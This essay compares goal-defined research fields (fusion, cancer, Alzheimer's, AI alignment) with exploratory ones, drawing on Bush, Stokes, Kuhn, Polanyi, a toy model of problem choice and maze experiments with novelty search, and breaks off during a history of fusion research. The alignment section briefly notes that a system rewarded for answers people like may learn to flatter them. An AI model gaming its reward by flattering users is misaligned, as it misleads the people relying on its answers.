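# Goal-defined research on hard problems: fusion, cancer, Alzheimer's disease and AI alignment

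## What does it mean to define a field by its goal?

Research fields differ in what their members count as success. Molecular biology, the study of the molecules that carry heredity and run the cell, grew quickly after James Watson and Francis Crick published the double-helix structure of DNA in 1953. Over the following decades, almost any discovery about genes, proteins or viruses counted as progress, whether or not anyone had been looking for it. Controlled fusion research, which also dates from the 1950s, aims to build a machine that joins light atomic nuclei and produces usable power. Fusion physicists have learned a great deal about hot ionised gas and value that knowledge, but the field will reach its aim only when a plant delivers power, and no plant has done so after some seventy years.

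People usually expect young fields to advance quickly. Fusion research and molecular biology were about equally young in 1955, but molecular biology seems to have advanced much faster. Fusion may simply be the harder subject. Another possible explanation is that molecular biologists could work on whatever led easily to discoveries, while fusion researchers had a fixed goal. If that is right, it is relevant to other fields whose goals were set in advance, including the search for a cure for cancer, the search for a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, and perhaps the effort to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems do what people intend.

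In a *goal-defined field*, success means achieving one outcome fixed in advance. In an *exploratory field*, researchers choose their problems as they go and count whatever they discover as success. The difference is clearest when a project turns up something interesting that doesn't serve its purpose. *A Science Funding System Beyond the Linear Model*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, describes research the Department of Defense funded on the ecological management of land on American military bases. The department stopped funding the research when it no longer helped with decisions about the land, although it was still scientifically interesting. An exploratory laboratory would have had good reason to continue. The essay calls goal-directed work like the department's mission-directed research, and judges it by whether it achieves its aims or shows empirically that they can't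 be achieved.

### Bush's case for free inquiry

Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed American war research, made the classic case for letting scientists choose their own problems. In *Science—the Endless Frontier*, a report to the president, Bush (1945) held that progress on a broad front comes from "the free play of free intellects", each following curiosity. He argued that basic research, done "without thought of practical ends", builds up general knowledge that applied researchers draw on. Nobody can predict what a single investigation will yield, but some fraction of many investigations will prove useful, often for a purpose the investigators never had in mind. By this reasoning, a funder who pays only for work that looks relevant to a goal reduces the supply of useful knowledge. Bush thought industrial laboratories were "inhibited by preconceived goals", and he expected advances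 against cancer and heart disease to come from fundamental discoveries in unrelated subjects.

Taken alone, that implies goal-defined fields will do badly, but Bush also reported successes from directed work. The death rate from disease in the US Army had fallen from 14.1 per thousand in the First World War to 0.6 in the Second, and he credited government coordination with getting penicillin to the troops in a fraction of the time it would otherwise have taken. He reconciled the two claims by arguing that the wartime advances were possible because scientists had accumulated a large backlog of basic findings before the war, and because the government had coordinated the work without dictating how anyone should do it. On this reading, a fixed goal does some good once the basic understanding exists, but does harm when that understanding is missing and nobody knows which subject will supply it.

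Bush's evidence for this is thin. He cited a few wartime successes that he chose himself, in a report that asked for public money for universities. The political scientist Donald Stokes argued in *Completing the Bush Model* that American scientists wanted federal money to continue after the war, but with much less federal control over what they studied, and that Bush's account of basic science helped them get this.

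### Two questions in place of one line

Stokes's deeper objection was to the picture of research that readers took from Bush, a single line from basic to applied on which more interest in use meant less interest in understanding. Louis Pasteur does not fit on that line. He wanted to understand microbes at the most fundamental level, and in his mature career he never did a study without an application. So Stokes asked separately whether a quest for fundamental understanding drives a piece of research and whether considerations of use drive it. The answers give four cells, three of which he named after scientists or inventors.

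| | Use does not drive the work | Use drives the work |
|---|---|---|
| **Understanding drives the work** | Niels Bohr: a model of the atom | Louis Pasteur: disease, spoilage and the microbes behind them |
| **Understanding does not drive the work** | no name given | Thomas Edison: commercial electric lighting |

Edison's work shows how a fixed goal can lead a researcher to pass up a discovery. One night he heated a filament in a vacuum and observed a flow of electric charge, now called the Edison effect. He wrote it down and went back to lighting. Stokes, borrowing the point from the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg, suggested that Edison might have shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the electron had he stopped to ask what the effect meant. This was a loss for physics, but probably not for electric lighting.

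A field is defined by its goal when its members cannot swap the target for an easier one and still claim success. Interest in applications alone does not impose this constraint. Pasteur studied diseases of silkworms, anthrax in sheep and cattle, cholera in chickens, the spoilage of wine and milk, and rabies in people. These were all practical problems, and if he had failed at one, he could have turned to another. A researcher on Alzheimer's disease is as practical as Pasteur but has much less freedom to switch problems.

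Stokes also saw no reason to treat either of his questions as yes-or-no, and goal-defined and exploratory fields are likewise ends of a scale. His remarks on biology blur the contrast between molecular biology and fusion, because he thought that both scientific and applied aims had shaped modern biology, including molecular biology. A weaker contrast remains, because although medical hopes influenced molecular biologists, no single medical result decided whether their field had succeeded.

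The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, falls near the middle. Cook-Deegan (2023), in *Research for health*, described it as having twin goals. Congress divides most of the money among institutes that correspond to diseases, which is a judgement about need. Reviewers within the NIH then choose projects mainly for their scientific promise, so a cancer grant can fund exploratory work from a goal-defined budget. Cook-Deegan wrote that there is no way to tell for sure how well the agency balances the two.

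None of this makes one position on the scale better than another. *Learning Sciences Research and Pasteur's Quadrant* points out that Stokes did not argue that everyone should work as Pasteur did, or that governments should favour such work. A conference abstract, *Donald Stokes' Un-Named Quadrant*, proposes naming the empty cell after the physicist Enrico Fermi, for work that uses existing knowledge to produce something people want, as the atomic bomb project used nuclear physics. The proposal fits the grid badly, because the empty cell is for work not driven by use, and use plainly drove the bomb. But it describes the same situation as Bush's penicillin example, in which the goal was fixed and much of the science was already known.

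### Progress per unit of effort

To say that a field is slow, one needs a measure. *Research productivity* is progress on a stated measure divided by the research effort that produced it. Suppose that plant breeders are trying to raise a crop's yield:

- Early on, 100 researchers raise the yield by 4 percent in a year: 4 ÷ 100 = 0.04 points per researcher.
- Later, 400 researchers raise the yield by 4 percent in a year: 4 ÷ 400 = 0.01 points per researcher.

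The yield grows as fast as ever, but research productivity has fallen by three quarters. A field that adds people can keep up its rate of progress even as its productivity falls.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues applied this ratio to several industries and to the American economy as a whole, and concluded that the answer was yes. They found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. For the whole economy, they estimated that research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity had fallen 41-fold.

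The measured fall in research productivity depends on what counts as research effort. For cancer, Bloom and colleagues divided years of life saved by the number of publications. Between 1975 and 2006, this ratio fell by a factor of 1.2 when they counted all publications on cancer, and by a factor of 4.8 when they counted only those on clinical trials.

Changing the measure of progress can turn an apparent decline in research productivity into a rise. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) studied American firms from 1977 onward. Real research spending had tripled while growth in sales per worker had stayed roughly flat, which looks like the same decline that Bloom and colleagues reported. But when Fort and colleagues counted patents as the output, patents per research dollar had risen. They grant that patents capture only some ideas, so the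 result doesn't show that ideas in general are as easy to find as before. It does show that a claim about falling research productivity needs to specify which output is being measured.

This problem is especially severe in goal-defined fields. If net electricity is the only measure, the research productivity of fusion has been zero every year and will stay at zero until a plant works. That number is correct but nearly useless, because it would be the same for a field one year from success and a field with no hope of it. So researchers use an *intermediate measure*, a quantity meant to track progress toward the goal. Fusion physicists use fuel temperature, among other things, and Alzheimer's researchers have used the removal of amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. An intermediate measure gives them new information every year, but it can also improve for decades without the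 goal getting any closer if the link between the two is weaker than researchers supposed.

### Why people expect young fields to do well

*Returns to youth* is the high yield per unit of effort that people often credit to the early years of a field. The usual reason given is that the first researchers solve the easier problems, so each later result takes more effort. Bush drew on the same intuition in his letter to the president when he called science a "largely unexplored hinterland" for the pioneer. A second reason is that newcomers to a new field have less to learn before they reach the edge of what anyone knows. Fort and colleagues cite Benjamin Jones's 2009 finding that researchers' age at first invention and the size of their teams both rise as knowledge accumulates.

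Research productivity may not fall steadily as a field ages. In the cancer figures of Bloom and colleagues, it rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s and only then fell, and they suggested that in some areas ideas may get easier to find before they get harder. Cancer research was not a new field in 1975, though, so the rise is weak evidence about a field's earliest years.

More basically, a falling ratio shows that ideas are getting harder to find only if extra researchers produce extra ideas. According to *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of the methods economists use here, nothing in the work of Bloom and colleagues or in its data supports that assumption for the American economy, and a similar criticism applies to the industries they studied. If extra researchers add little, the ratio falls simply because there are more of them. Young fields are usually small, so some of their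 apparent advantage may come from having few researchers rather than from being young.

### Alignment, and the argument under test

*Alignment* research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than people. This research is needed because developers train modern AI systems rather than writing out their behaviour rule by rule. They adjust a system over a great many trials until its outputs score well on some measure, but it can score well without having learned what they wanted. For example, a system that people reward for answers they like may learn to flatter them. The problem is harder when the system is more capable than the people checking it, because they can no longer reliably tell a good answer from one that only looks good. The field is young, and most of its present methods are about ten years old or less. Like fusion power,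 it is named after the outcome it seeks.

Those two facts pull in opposite directions. Youth suggests that fast progress is on offer, while a fixed goal may cancel much of the benefit of youth. Written out, the argument for the pessimistic side has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Young fields do well because their members can pick the easy problems that are still open.
2. Members of a goal-defined field cannot pick in this way, because the goal settles which problems they have to solve.
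3. Alignment is a goal-defined field.
4. Therefore the youth of alignment is little reason to expect fast progress in it.

Someone who accepts all three premises cannot argue that alignment still has easy discoveries left because the field is new. They could still be hopeful about alignment because of the money going into it or the speed of its experiments. A goal-defined field can move quickly for reasons other than being new, as the penicillin program did.

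Premise 1 may give only part of the reason young fields do well. If they also do well because newcomers can learn everything relevant in a year, then a young goal-defined field keeps that advantage and loses only part of the benefit of being young. How much it loses depends on how researchers choose problems, so whether premise 1 holds depends on what a young field loses when its target is fixed in advance.

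Premise 2 is too strong. Most goals can be reached by several *routes*, and researchers can choose among them. But each route has *necessary parts*, subproblems that researchers must solve for that route to work. Testing the premise therefore requires looking at how slow fusion, cancer research and Alzheimer's drug development have really been, and why some goal-defined programs succeeded quickly. Even if every program had been slow, the cause might have been difficulty, funding or slow feedback (a long wait to learn whether an attempt has worked) rather than the fixed goal.

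So far, little more than a name supports Premise 3. Whether a goal defines alignment as it does fusion depends on what alignment researchers accept as a result, and on whether they could reach the goal in stages that are each valuable in themselves. If they could, alignment would be closer to the middle of the scale than fusion is, and the field's youth would be a correspondingly stronger reason for researchers and funders to choose it.

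## What does a young field lose when its target is fixed in advance?

People who expect a young field to advance quickly are often thinking of the easy problems that nobody has had time to solve yet. How much researchers lose by having a fixed target depends on how much harder its problems are than the easy ones they could have picked instead. A small model can illustrate this loss with numbers, but they are invented and don't describe any real field.

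### A model of problem choice

A researcher-year is one person's work for a year. Suppose the easiest problems in a field need 1 researcher-year, the hardest need 10,000, and the rest are spread evenly between them on a logarithmic scale. Then a quarter of the problems need 1 to 10 researcher-years, a quarter need 10 to 100, a quarter need 100 to 1,000, and a quarter need 1,000 to 10,000.

Writing each effort as a power of ten puts every problem on a line from 0 to 4. A problem at 0 needs 1 researcher-year, a problem at 2 needs 100, and a problem at 4 needs 10,000. If *n* problems fall on this line at random, they divide it on average into *n* + 1 equal gaps. The *k*th easiest problem therefore sits on average at 4*k*/(*n* + 1), and its typical effort is 10 raised to that power. Three cases show what a fixed target does:

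- Researchers who can start with the easiest of 20 problems find it at 4 × 1/21 = 0.19 on average, so their first success typically takes 10^0.19, or about 1.5 researcher-years.
- Researchers with one fixed problem find it at 4 × 1/2 = 2 on average, so it typically takes 100.
- Researchers whose goal has five necessary parts must solve the hardest of the five, which sits at 4 × 5/6 = 3.33 on average and typically takes about 2,150.

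"Typical" here means the average position on the line, converted back into researcher-years. The ordinary average is much higher, nearly 1,100 researcher-years for one fixed problem, because a few very hard problems pull it up.

When the goal is fixed, researchers can't exchange a hard problem for an easy one, which raises the typical effort from 1.5 to 100 researcher-years. If the goal has five necessary parts, they can't leave any of them out, which raises the typical effort on the hardest part to 2,150. Researchers may get lucky with a single problem, since one in four needs less than 10 researcher-years, but the chance that all five parts need less than 10 is about one in a thousand.

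### Early success comes in the parts

The same formula gives the typical effort for each of the five parts, listed from easiest to hardest. Each takes about 4.6 times as much work as the one before. The last column is calculated for 50 researchers solving the parts one at a time, in that order.

| Part | Typical effort (researcher-years) | Running total | Years after founding when 50 researchers finish it |
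|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 22 | 26 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 100 | 126 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 464 | 590 | 12 |
| 5 | 2,150 | 2,740 | 55 |

The researchers finish four of the five parts with about a fifth of the total effort. A reviewer in year 3 would find three parts done and could fairly call it a young field doing well. A reviewer in year 40 would find that nobody had finished a part for 28 years, even though the researchers were as able and as numerous as before. So a goal-defined field does have returns to youth, but they appear in the parts and not in the goal. If the number of finished parts is the intermediate measure, the field looks 80 percent complete in year 12, with 43 years of work still to come.

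Researchers who are free to choose their problems also slow down. They start with the easiest of their 20 problems and solve the first five in about 22 researcher-years, which takes 50 people less than six months. But the tenth problem typically needs about 80 researcher-years and the eleventh about 125. By the middle of the list, their next problem is about as hard as a single fixed problem would have been. Their advantage is that every early result counts as a full success.

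### Choosing among routes

Most goals have more than one route, which gives researchers some of their freedom back. Suppose there are four routes, each with five necessary parts of its own, and researchers take the route whose hardest part is the least hard. For a single route, the chance that the hardest part lies beyond a fraction *x* of the line is 1 − *x*⁵. The chance that this is true of all four routes is (1 − *x*⁵)⁴. Integrating that from 0 to 1 gives the average position of the best route's hardest part, as a fraction of the line:

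5/6 × 10/11 × 15/16 × 20/21 = 0.676

Multiplying by 4 gives 2.71, or about 510 researcher-years, so choosing among four routes cuts the work needed for the hardest part to about a quarter. That is still five times as much as one fixed problem typically needs, and more than 300 times as much as the easiest of 20 needs.

This saving shrinks if the routes overlap. If all four share one necessary part, the hardest part of the best route typically needs about 650 researcher-years. If they share three, it needs about 1,170, and if they share all five, having four routes saves nothing. Four groups with different names and methods may therefore offer much less benefit than four fully separate routes would.

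### How far the numbers depend on the assumptions

The model assumes that researchers can see beforehand which problems are easy. If they can't, and pick one of the 20 at random, they typically need 100 researcher-years, the same as people with one fixed problem. They could instead divide their time equally among all 20 until they solve one, which would take about 30 researcher-years (20 × 1.5). That is still less than a third of 100, but it is 20 times what they would need if they could identify the easiest problem beforehand.

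Choosing a route also depends on foresight. Researchers who pick one of the four blindly again need 2,150 for the hardest part. If four teams each attacked the hardest part of a different route until one of them succeeded, their total effort would be almost the same, about 4 × 510, or 2,040, but they would get an answer about four times sooner.

The assumption that difficulties are independent matters just as much. If problems within a field tended to be equally hard, for example because they all needed the same missing instrument, the easiest of 20 would be no easier than the rest, and researchers would gain nothing by choosing freely. The five parts of a goal would then typically need 100 researcher-years each, 500 in all, with no quick early successes. The advantage of choosing freely depends on how much the problems vary in difficulty. If the hardest problems needed a million researcher-years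 instead of 10,000, the easiest of 20 would still typically need only about 2, but the hardest of five parts would typically need 100,000.

The model also leaves out how solving one part can help solve the next. If solving the easy parts makes the hard ones easier, the last part will take less than 2,150 and the field will reach the goal sooner. Solutions from outside the field could also help, but researchers who look only at the goal might miss them.

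### Problems that may have no solution

Every problem in the model can be solved with enough effort. The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn doubted, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), that this was true of the problems people most want solved. He thought that in settled periods scientists work within a *paradigm*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry *Thomas Kuhn*, a paradigm supplies them with puzzles and the tools for solving them. A puzzle in this sense must have an assured solution and rules about what counts as one. Kuhn wrote that "a cure for cancer or the design of a lasting peace" are often not puzzles, because they may have no solution. He compared such problems to a jigsaw whose pieces come at random from two different boxes. Failure to assemble it would be no evidence of a lack of skill.

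Kuhn argued that scientists persist with stubborn problems because they believe that someone skilful enough will solve them. For decades, mathematicians who tried to derive the Moon's motion from Newton's laws got the wrong answer, and some proposed changing the law of gravity at short distances. The rest kept the law, and in 1750 one of them worked out how to apply it correctly. Kuhn also thought that science in settled periods seems to progress so fast partly because scientists concentrate on problems that only their own lack of ingenuity should keep them from solving. They dismiss others as belonging to another discipline, or as too problematic to be worth the time.

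To add Kuhn's point to the model, suppose that existing ideas offer no solution to one problem in ten. Researchers who can choose among 20 problems will hardly notice, but those with one fixed problem run a 10 percent risk of never succeeding. If a goal has five necessary parts, the risk that at least one is unsolvable is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. With four separate routes, the risk that every route contains an unsolvable part is 0.41⁴, or about 3 percent. Several routes therefore protect researchers better against an impossible part than against a merely difficult one.

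Kuhn mentioned cancer only as a passing example, and he said only that such problems "may not" have a solution. Even if curing cancer isn't a puzzle in his sense, parts of the search for a cure can be. For instance, researchers now have the tools to find out which genes are damaged in a particular tumour.

His account also makes youth look like less of an advantage. A field gets its puzzles from a paradigm, which a new field may not have. In the eighteenth century, experimenters measured electrical attraction with pan balances and got results that were neither consistent nor simple. Nobody could build on the measurements until there was a theory to connect them to. A field at that stage has plenty of unsolved problems, but its members can't tell which ones they can solve. In the model's terms, they are choosing blindly, so the free choice that should help a young field helps much less.

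### Polanyi's case for letting scientists choose

Freedom to choose has uses besides finding easy problems. Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, argued that a scientist should pick a problem "neither too hard nor too easy for him", because an easy problem wastes some of the scientist's ability and one that is too hard wastes all of it. He thought the right problem was the one that most excited the person working on it. If he was right, the effort a problem needs depends partly on who takes it on, and people who choose for themselves will often choose problems that suit them. Researchers in a goal-defined field can keep much of this benefit if nobody tells them which part of the goal to work on.

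Polanyi also compared research to a group of helpers trying to finish a very large jigsaw puzzle as quickly as possible. If they share out the pieces and work separately, they get almost nowhere, because few of the pieces that any one of them holds will fit together. They do far better if they work in sight of each other, so that each can respond when someone else places a piece. A director who decided every move would reduce the group to the effectiveness of one person. Polanyi concluded that central direction would bring science "virtually to a standstill".

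Polanyi described the end result of both the jigsaw and science as unknown. But the helpers still have a fixed goal, which is to complete the picture, even if they can't tell what it will show. They are free to choose the next piece. The analogy therefore supports letting researchers decide who does what, and it applies as well to a goal-defined field as to an exploratory one. To show that nobody can aim research at a distant use, Polanyi recalled a BBC radio programme in January 1945 on which he and the philosopher Bertrand Russell were asked about technical uses of Einstein's theory of relativity. Neither could think of one. A few months later the first atomic bomb exploded, releasing energy in accordance with Einstein's equation. Polanyi argued that Einstein could not have planned for this when he began, because another dozen or more major discoveries had to come first.

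The example is good evidence that nobody in 1905 could have predicted how relativity would be used. It is much weaker evidence against goals, because the atomic bomb came from a program with a definite goal. *Mission-led funding is mission impossible* (2026), an opinion piece by the biologist Austen Ganley on New Zealand's plans for science funding, uses the same bomb as its example of what goal-directed funding does well. Ganley divides research into an exploratory phase that produces new understanding and a development phase that turns it into a solution, and he thinks missions suit only the second.

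Polanyi's other evidence was a committee that failed. In 1945 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, agreed to list subjects that universities were neglecting. Polanyi sat on its chemistry committee, found the results vague and trivial, and reported that universities seemed to ignore them. This is evidence that eminent scientists are bad at ranking the whole of science, but it is less relevant to a field whose members already agree on what they want. Polanyi also allowed that scientists would willingly turn to public tasks in an emergency, and he deliberately left out research in industrial and government laboratories, where much goal-directed work takes place.

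### Robots in a maze

Polanyi had no way to run the same search with and without a goal. Two computer scientists later did this with simulated robots. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, bred small neural networks, programs that turn sensor readings into movements, to steer a robot through a maze. Their program kept a population of 250 networks, selected the higher-scoring ones to reproduce with small random changes, and repeated this up to 250,000 times. They compared three ways of scoring:

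- *Objective search* gave a network a higher score the closer its robot finished to the goal.
- *Novelty search* gave a network a higher score the further its robot finished from the places where other robots had finished, in whatever direction.
- Random scoring ignored what the robot did.

In all three cases, a run succeeded when a robot finished within five units of the goal.

| Maze | Objective search | Novelty search | Random scoring |
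|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not tried |

Both main methods always solved the medium maze, but objective search needed 56,334 trials on average and novelty search 18,274. The hard maze had dead ends close to the goal. Robots that drove into one scored well and produced more robots that did the same, while the way out led through places further from the goal, where scores were lower. Lehman and Stanley use the term *deception* for a measure of progress that leads the search the wrong way like this. They compare it to a woven finger trap, which tightens when the wearer pulls and loosens only when the wearer pushes both fingers further in.

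Lehman and Stanley ran a second experiment on a simulated two-legged robot that had to learn to walk. Over 50 runs, controllers bred for novelty walked 4.04 metres on average in 15 seconds, and controllers bred for distance walked 2.88 metres. The best controller bred for novelty walked 13.7 metres, and the best bred for distance walked 6.8 metres. This is probably because a robot that swings its legs and falls over covers almost no distance, so objective search discards it, even though swinging the legs is a step towards walking. They call such intermediate results *stepping stones*, and argue that the more ambitious the goal, the harder it is to devise a score that rewards them.

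Stanley and Lehman later extended the argument from robots to society. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), they argue that pursuing ambitious objectives gets in the way of great achievements, in science funding and education as well as in computing. In *Novelty Wins, “Straight Toward Objective” Loses!*, Hersh (2015) welcomed the book on behalf of scientists who want to follow their interests, and applied its lesson to cancer, poverty and obesity.

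Many advances depended on earlier work that nobody aiming at the final result would have chosen. The review *[Book Review] Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* gives the hypothetical example of someone a thousand years ago who thought of computation and made it a goal. In *Review Essay* (2026), kingcnut points out that this person would have needed, among other things, the vacuum tube, which engineers first used to detect radio signals. ENIAC, the first general-purpose programmable computer, contained about 18,000 vacuum tubes. Ganley gives an example from medicine. Biologists studying yeast, which cannot get cancer, found the "brakes" that limit its growth. Human cells have the same brakes, cancer cells escape them, and the discovery led to treatments.

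### Using a goal to judge success and using it to steer

Objective search failed in the hard maze because Lehman and Stanley measured closeness by the straight-line distance to the goal, which, according to *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), ignores the walls. If they had measured the distance along the corridors, every move in the right direction would have raised the score and no dead end would have looked attractive. Researchers often can't get a measure this good, however, because it would require a map of the route to the goal, and a field that had such a map would be close to finished.

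Lehman and Stanley's novelty search still had a goal. The program checked whether each robot had reached it and stopped when one did, but it didn't use the goal to decide which robots should reproduce. Researchers can likewise accept only a cure as success while still following leads that don't seem to bring one closer. The maze results are a reason not to judge every project by how close it appears to bring the goal, but they are much weaker evidence that having a goal slows a field down.

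Novelty search also needs a fairly small space to search. In the maze with two walls missing, a robot could always do something new by driving off into the empty area outside, but it learned nothing about the maze that way. Novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs in this maze, not significantly better than objective search. *Particle Swarm Optimization based on Novelty Search* (2022) notes that in the long run the method behaves like a uniform random search over possible behaviours, although it beats plain random search. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) says that novelty search "becomes lost in unrestricted domains". Scientists have far more experiments to choose from than a robot in a closed maze has places to stop, so pursuing novelty alone would probably serve them badly.

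The result seems solid within its narrow setting. *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022) reports a new comparison of objective search and novelty search on three mazes. Both methods solved 50 runs on the easiest maze. On the two harder ones, objective search solved none, while novelty search solved 23 and 14. In their 2011 paper, Lehman and Stanley themselves warned against concluding that novelty search is "better".

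People who apply the lesson to science usually replace novelty with a narrower criterion. According to kingcnut, Stanley and Lehman recommend following what is interesting and relying on experienced people to recognise it. Polanyi describes a similar filter, in which scientists judge each other's work by its plausibility, scientific value and originality. The members of an exploratory field are therefore guided by their colleagues' judgement of what is worth knowing. Experiments with robots can't show whether this works better than pursuing a practical goal. Studies that compare free with directed research grants come closer to answering that question.

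Stanley and Lehman also accept that objectives work when they are modest. kingcnut argues that the Moon landings, which look like an ambitious goal reached by a directed program, fit this account because engineers could by then break most of the remaining work into known kinds of problem. They could not have done so in 1865, when Jules Verne imagined firing people into space from a cannon. The distinction is reasonable, but it has to be drawn before the outcome is known. If a goal counts as modest whenever somebody reaches it, no success could count against the theory.

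### What a goal is good for

A goal helps people decide which discoveries to take further. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin by accident, but he could not purify it into a usable drug, and a team led by Howard Florey did much of that work. Lehman and Stanley expected a similar division of labour in computing. Novelty search doesn't reward improving a solution once it has found one, so they suggested finding rough solutions by novelty and then tuning them with an objective. *Novelty search employed into the development of cancer treatment simulations* (2020) supports combining the two. When the score for simulated treatments included novelty as well as the objective, the search found better solutions faster in its early stages, and medium and high weights on novelty worked best. Because the experiment was run entirely on computers, it is evidence about search methods rather than cancer.

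The model shows the same benefit when someone needs one particular problem solved. Suppose that a disease depends on the middle problem in a list of 21. Researchers who always take the easiest problem left will solve ten others first, which takes about 190 researcher-years, and then spend 100 on the one that matters. Researchers who aim at it from the start spend only the 100. The first group would make ten more discoveries and look more successful in most fields, but patients would wait almost three times as long for the one they need.

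### Forgotten fields

The historical comparison that makes exploratory fields look fast may also suffer from *survivorship bias*. During the Second World War, the US Navy planned to add armour where returning bombers had the most damage. As UnHerd recounts, the statistician Abraham Wald pointed out that bombers hit elsewhere had mostly not come back, and he recommended armouring the engines. People who compare molecular biology with fusion may be making the Navy's mistake, because an exploratory field that finds little loses its members and funding and is then forgotten. Polanyi argued that funding should move in this way, from exhausted subjects to growing ones.

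A goal-defined field disappears when researchers reach its goal, because it has nothing left to do. If they reach it quickly, nobody lists the field among the great unsolved problems. A field that hasn't reached its goal can survive decades of disappointment because people still want the cure or the power plant.

The model gives an idea of how large this bias could be. Suppose there are two groups of fields, one exploratory and one goal-defined, and every field starts with one random problem, so no one has any freedom to choose. If people remember only the exploratory fields that succeeded within 100 researcher-years, the typical effort among those is 10. If they think only of the goal-defined fields that are still going after 100 researcher-years, the typical effort is 1,000. The exploratory fields seem a hundred times faster, although the two groups started out alike.

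Real memories are less selective than this, since people also remember goals that were reached quickly, such as penicillin and the atomic bomb. But famous fields are a biased sample in both directions, and this bias must explain some of the apparent harm of a fixed goal. A fair comparison would start from a list of fields made when they were founded, including those that later failed.

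## How slow has controlled fusion been, and why?

Controlled fusion has yet to supply any electricity, though the United States began to fund it in 1951. Yet for about twenty years up to the mid-1990s, the power that physicists got from their best fusion machines grew much faster than the transistor density of computer chips. These gains have not led to electricity because physicists have made much more progress on holding hot fuel in place than on the other things a fusion plant must do.

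### What a fusion plant has to do

Light atomic nuclei release energy when they fuse. The easiest pair to fuse is deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, which form a helium nucleus and a neutron. Nuclei repel each other, so the fuel must be extremely hot for them to collide fast enough to fuse. Even then, according to Dean, in *Fifty years of U.S. fusion research* (2002), two nuclei that approach each other are about a thousand times more likely to scatter than to fuse. The hot ionised gas, called a *plasma*, therefore has to stay together long enough for each nucleus to collide many times.

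In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out the conditions for a useful reactor. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, retrace his reasoning, which began with temperature. Each fusion reaction produces a helium nucleus, which carries a fifth of the energy and can stay in the plasma and heat it, and a neutron, which escapes with the rest. The plasma loses energy as radiation. Both the heating and this loss grow with the square of the density, so which is larger depends only on temperature. Below about 50 million degrees Celsius, the plasma radiates more energy than its reactions put back.

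Heat also leaks out of a real plasma. Physicists describe the leak by the *energy confinement time*, τ, which is the heat in the plasma divided by the rate at which it escapes. If *n* is the number of nuclei per cubic metre and *T* is the temperature in units of energy, each cubic metre holds 3*nT* of heat and leaks 3*nT*/τ. In a steady plasma, the heat coming in equals the heat going out:

*fRn*² + *Rn*²/*Q* = *Bn*² + 3*nT*/τ

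Here *Rn*² is the fusion power per cubic metre, and *f* is the fifth of it that heats the plasma. *Q* is the *gain*, the fusion power divided by the heating that the plasma absorbs from outside, so the second term is that outside heating. *Bn*² is the loss by radiation. Both *R* and *B* depend only on temperature. Rearranging gives:

*n*τ = 3*T* ÷ [(*f* + 1/*Q*)*R* − *B*]

At any given temperature, a particular gain requires a particular value of density multiplied by confinement time (*n*τ). The requirements on *T* and *n*τ are the *Lawson criteria*. Multiplying *n*τ by the temperature gives the *triple product*, which physicists use to compare machines. Wurzel and Hsu (2025), in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, calculated it for ST40, a machine built by Tokamak Energy. The density was 5.5 × 10¹⁹ nuclei per cubic metre, the temperature 9.6 thousand electronvolts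 (keV), or about 110 million degrees, and the confinement time 0.012 seconds, so the triple product was 6.3 × 10¹⁸ keV·s/m³. A good magnetic machine at about 20 keV needs roughly 10²¹, about 160 times as much, to get out as much energy as goes into heating it.

The triple product is an intermediate measure, and it can mislead. Density and confinement time can make up for each other. Magnets can hold a thin plasma for a second or so, and lasers can crush a pellet to enormous density for less than a billionth of a second. But neither density nor confinement time can make up for a temperature that is too low. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories passed a triple product of 10²¹ with MagLIF, which magnetises its fuel and then crushes it, but at only 2.6 keV. That is below Lawson's minimum for a plasma to heat itself, so the machine was much further from breaking even than its triple product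 suggested.

A plant must also cover its own electricity use. *Scientific gain* is the fusion energy divided by the energy that the machine delivers to the fuel or its container, and *wall-plug gain* is the fusion energy divided by the electricity that the machine draws from the grid. The two can differ greatly. Suppose, to take invented but reasonable figures, that a laser turns 10 percent of its electricity into light and a plant turns 40 percent of its heat into electricity:

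- With a scientific gain of 4, the laser uses 10 units of electricity to make 1 unit of light, the fuel releases 4 units of heat, and the plant recovers 1.6 units of electricity.
- With a gain of 25, the plant recovers the 10 units it used and has nothing to sell.
- With a gain of 100, it makes 40 units and can sell 30.

Wurzel and Hsu estimate that practical laser fusion will probably need a scientific gain of at least 100. For magnetic fusion, where heating the fuel wastes less electricity, they put the figure at about 20.

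A plant needs more than gain. Neutrons carry 80 percent of the energy, and magnets can't hold them because they have no charge. A plant must surround the plasma with a *blanket* containing lithium, which absorbs the neutrons, turns their energy into heat for generating electricity, and uses some of them to make new tritium. The inner walls must also withstand years of neutron bombardment. The Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy* (2026) lists six areas in which the Department of Energy thinks researchers still have problems to solve. Confining the plasma is one, and the others are structural materials, the surfaces that face the plasma, the fuel cycle, the blanket, and the integration of the whole plant.

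### Fast growth, then a plateau

Physicists thought of most of the basic approaches to fusion in the 1950s, but the plasma proved much harder to contain than they had hoped. In the late 1960s Soviet physicists reported much better confinement in the *tokamak*, a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnetic fields hold the plasma away from the walls. Other countries soon copied it. In the mid-1970s the Americans, the Europeans and the Japanese each began a large tokamak: the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) at Princeton, the Joint European Torus (JET) in England, and JT-60 in Japan.

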